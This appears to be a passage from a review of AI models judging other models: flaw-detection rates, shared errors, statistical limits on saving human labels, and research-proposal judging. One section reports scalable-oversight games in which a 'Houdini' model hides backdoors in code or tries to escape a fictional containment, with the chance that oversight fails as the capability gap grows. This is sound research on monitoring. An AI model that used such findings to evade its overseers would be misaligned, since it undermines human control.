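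Programs were easier to judge, especially for the best model. In one competition problem, a program should print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. The attempted solution skips any height equal to the one before it, so it prints only two numbers if two of the tallest mountains tie. On the full set of programs, o3-mini rejected 98% of the flawed ones and 3% of the correct ones, performing about as well as a human programmer. Llama rejected 64% of the flawed programs and 29% of the correct ones.

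In the hardest test, Recchia and colleagues selected explanations that reached the right verdict on a program for a faulty reason, and asked models what was wrong with each explanation. The best model, o3-mini, identified the same problem as a human annotator in 24% of cases, and Llama did so in 7%. A second annotator matched the first in only 26%, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as the problem. The low scores still matter for anyone who wants one model to check another's critiques, because a right verdict seems to make an invented fault harder to notice.

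Newer models narrowed some of these gaps. In the conference version of the study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The best result rose from 66% to 80% for naming the flaw in medical answers, from 24% to 40% on critiques with the wrong reason, and only from 65% to 69% in science. When o3 had the correct solution beside the flawed one, it agreed with the expert about the first error 79% of the time, which suggests that models still overlook errors they can recognise.

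The clinician in the table did worse than most of the models, but only one clinician judged each question, and clinicians often disagree on these cases. Where human reviewers do worse than models more generally, human review can no longer serve as the stronger check, and one model has to judge another.

### Errors that models share

A second model is a useful check only if it doesn't make the same errors as the first. GPT-4 had answered most of the medical questions in *FindTheFlaws* incorrectly, and a judge that made the same mistakes would accept those answers.

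Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They start from error consistency, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper's own measure, CAPA, also accounts for the models' confidence and does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

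Correlated errors can make a judge miss many more mistakes, even if its own accuracy stays the same. Suppose one of these two models judges the other on yes-or-no questions by comparing answers. If their errors are independent, the judge is also wrong on 10% of the other model's mistakes, so it catches 90% of them. At an error consistency of 0.5, both models are wrong on 5.5% of all questions, so the judge misses 55% of the other model's mistakes. Its false alarms fall from 9% to 4.5% of all questions, so it also looks more dependable to anyone who counts only false alarms.

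Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If the trend continues, replacing a judge with a newer one will bring less improvement than the newer model's benchmark scores suggest. Shared mistakes also limit a panel of strong models, which fits the SLMJury result that voting barely helped.

Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' real accuracy. The partial correlation between similarity and marks was 0.60 to 0.65 for the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 0.35 to 0.45 for those with 32 billion or more. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but 67%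 of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. Choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve this, because models from different companies can also resemble each other.

In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. The strong models improved more on tasks where the two models' answers differed more, presumably because the weak model's labels then contained information the strong model lacked.

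### How many human labels a weak judge can save

Statistical correction can remove a judge's bias from an average, but it requires some human labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the model under test is better than the judge, using the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it supplies.

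Their starting point is a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge marks a large set of answers, and people mark a small one that the judge also marks:

estimated accuracy = judge's average mark on the large set + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the small set

The second term removes the judge's bias. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its marks say little about the human ones. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method using the same randomly drawn data is more precise, and that the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks:

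human labels needed with the judge / human labels needed without it ≥ 1 − ρ²

The theorem limits ρ² to at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. Counting false alarms helps explain this limit. A judge that approved every answer would be right exactly as often as the model. Compared with that judge, one that reports faults gains a correct verdict for each real fault it reports and loses one for each false alarm. If it is no more accurate than the model, it must raise at least as many false alarms as true reports, so its precision is at most 50%.

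The rest follows from an identity for two sets of yes-or-no marks:

ρ² = (r − f) × (precision − share of passed answers that are wrong)

For a judge that does better than guessing, the first factor is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge saves at most half of the labels. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The last column assumes unlimited free verdicts from the judge.

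| Judge | Wrong answers flagged (of 100) | Right answers flagged (of 900) | Judge's accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | ρ² | Human labels needed, per 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly weaker than the model | 80 | 90 | 89.0 | 47 | 0.31 | 690 |
| Equal to the model, no misses | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 50 | 0.44 | 560 |
| Much more accurate | 95 | 9 | 98.6 | 91 | 0.85 | 150 |

The judge in the first row has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which would be respectable in most of the studies above. It still saves less than a third of the labels, and more than half of the faults it reports do not exist.

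Dorner and colleagues had leading models of 2024 judge others on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on a chatbot benchmark. The savings in labels were mostly smaller than the limit of one half. A judge exceeded that limit only when it judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge express its confidence instead of a plain yes or no helped somewhat, but the savings for frontier models still did not exceed the limit.

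The choice of correction also matters more when the judge is weak. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated a judge that was right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers. For this judge, the Rogan–Gladen formula gave confidence intervals about ten times wider than those from the refined version of prediction-powered inference.

Without any correction, a weak judge distorts comparisons in a predictable direction. A formula from Lee and colleagues shows that a judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true value is below a threshold and understates it above:

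threshold = (1 − r) / ((1 − r) + f)

The threshold for the judge in the first row is 67%. That judge would report an accuracy of 83% for the model that is right 90% of the time, so it underestimates the best models the most.

A weaker judge can even reverse the order of the models. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and 80 of its own 100 answers are right. Two models get the same 80 right, but the first gets 5 more right and the second gets 15 more. The judge counts these extra right answers as errors, so it gives the first model 95 and the second 85, although the second is more accurate. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when every model tested gets right everything the judge gets right. Real models don't fully meet that condition, but when Llama 3 70B, with an accuracy of 79%, marked the ten best models on MMLU, it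 badly scrambled their ranking.

The theorem applies when judging is about as hard as the task. A judge that makes fewer errors than the model can save more labels, and one that makes half as many could in principle reduce the number needed to a quarter. An answer key makes a judge more accurate, and specialised training can too, as with the fine-tuned 8B judge of company rules. The theorem also concerns only the measurement of an average. A weak judge might still find individual faults worth knowing about, provided somebody can separate them from the false alarms.

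### Success as a function of the gap

How quickly does oversight fail as the overseen system pulls ahead? Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treated the matter as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

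A Guard wins 50% of the time against an equally rated opponent and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings, which measure skill at one game, with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena. They proposed that skill at a game stays flat until a model has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. Gemma 7B's failure to benefit from debate would fit the first stage, though Engels and colleagues did not test the model for this.

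They then had models play four games that resemble oversight. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the system is 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard does | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a 400-point gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, hardly affects the debaters | 51.7 |
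| Mafia | Finds the one hidden enemy in a group | Helps both sides, the Guards more | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a hidden malicious function in a program | Helps the attacker more | 10.0 |
| Wargames | Prevents a fictional AI from escaping | Helps the Guard, hardly affects the AI | 9.4 |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would score 50% there. All four estimates also assume the best possible use of intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so two checks that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time.

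The slopes differ so much between games that the design of the task matters as much as the gap. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers won more often because they more often produced a working backdoor. Their working backdoors were no better at deceiving the Guard than those of less capable attackers. That is reassuring about code of this kind, but the backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

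The percentages deserve little trust as forecasts because they extend straight lines fitted to a limited set of models, the games are short role-plays, and Chatbot Arena reflects both general ability and which answers people like. The qualitative finding seems most likely to last: a judge's own ability limits what it can oversee, by an amount that depends on the task.

### When there is no answer to check against

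All these experiments use tasks that have a right answer, even if the judge does not know it, but much of the work that people would like to give to AI has no right answer. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), models chose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's improvement over chance was a little over a third of people's.

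Even that score may overstate the model's ability. On 92 pairs, a judge that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 tests, and picking the best of several models favours a lucky one. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models, two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The set is too small to show that models are getting worse at judging research proposals, but the results give no sign that the rapid progress of 2026 in mathematics and programming has carried over to this task.

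The experts' own disagreement explains only part of the gap. If two experts each picked the better proposal 87% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 77% of the pairs, and a perfect judge would match either of them on only 87%. A judge that matched one of them on 60% would actually be right on about 64%, so the noisy labels would lower its score slightly, but it would still be a weak judge.

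When a judge is better than the experts who wrote the labels, the labels cannot show whether a disagreement is the judge's mistake or the experts'. In mathematics a proof checker can settle the dispute, and in programming a test often can. For a research proposal, the only test may be to carry out the research, and even if the project fails, that does not prove the rejected proposal was better.

*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions facing European executives, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work. But it tested only one leading model as a judge, and it acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers.

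A stronger judge is therefore not enough by itself, because without a standard no one can confirm that it is stronger at this particular task. Breaking the judgment into parts that can be checked has worked better. In PRBench, experts wrote the criteria, and even the small-tier o4-mini applied them about as well as an expert. But the experts had already made the difficult judgment when they decided which criteria a good answer should meet.
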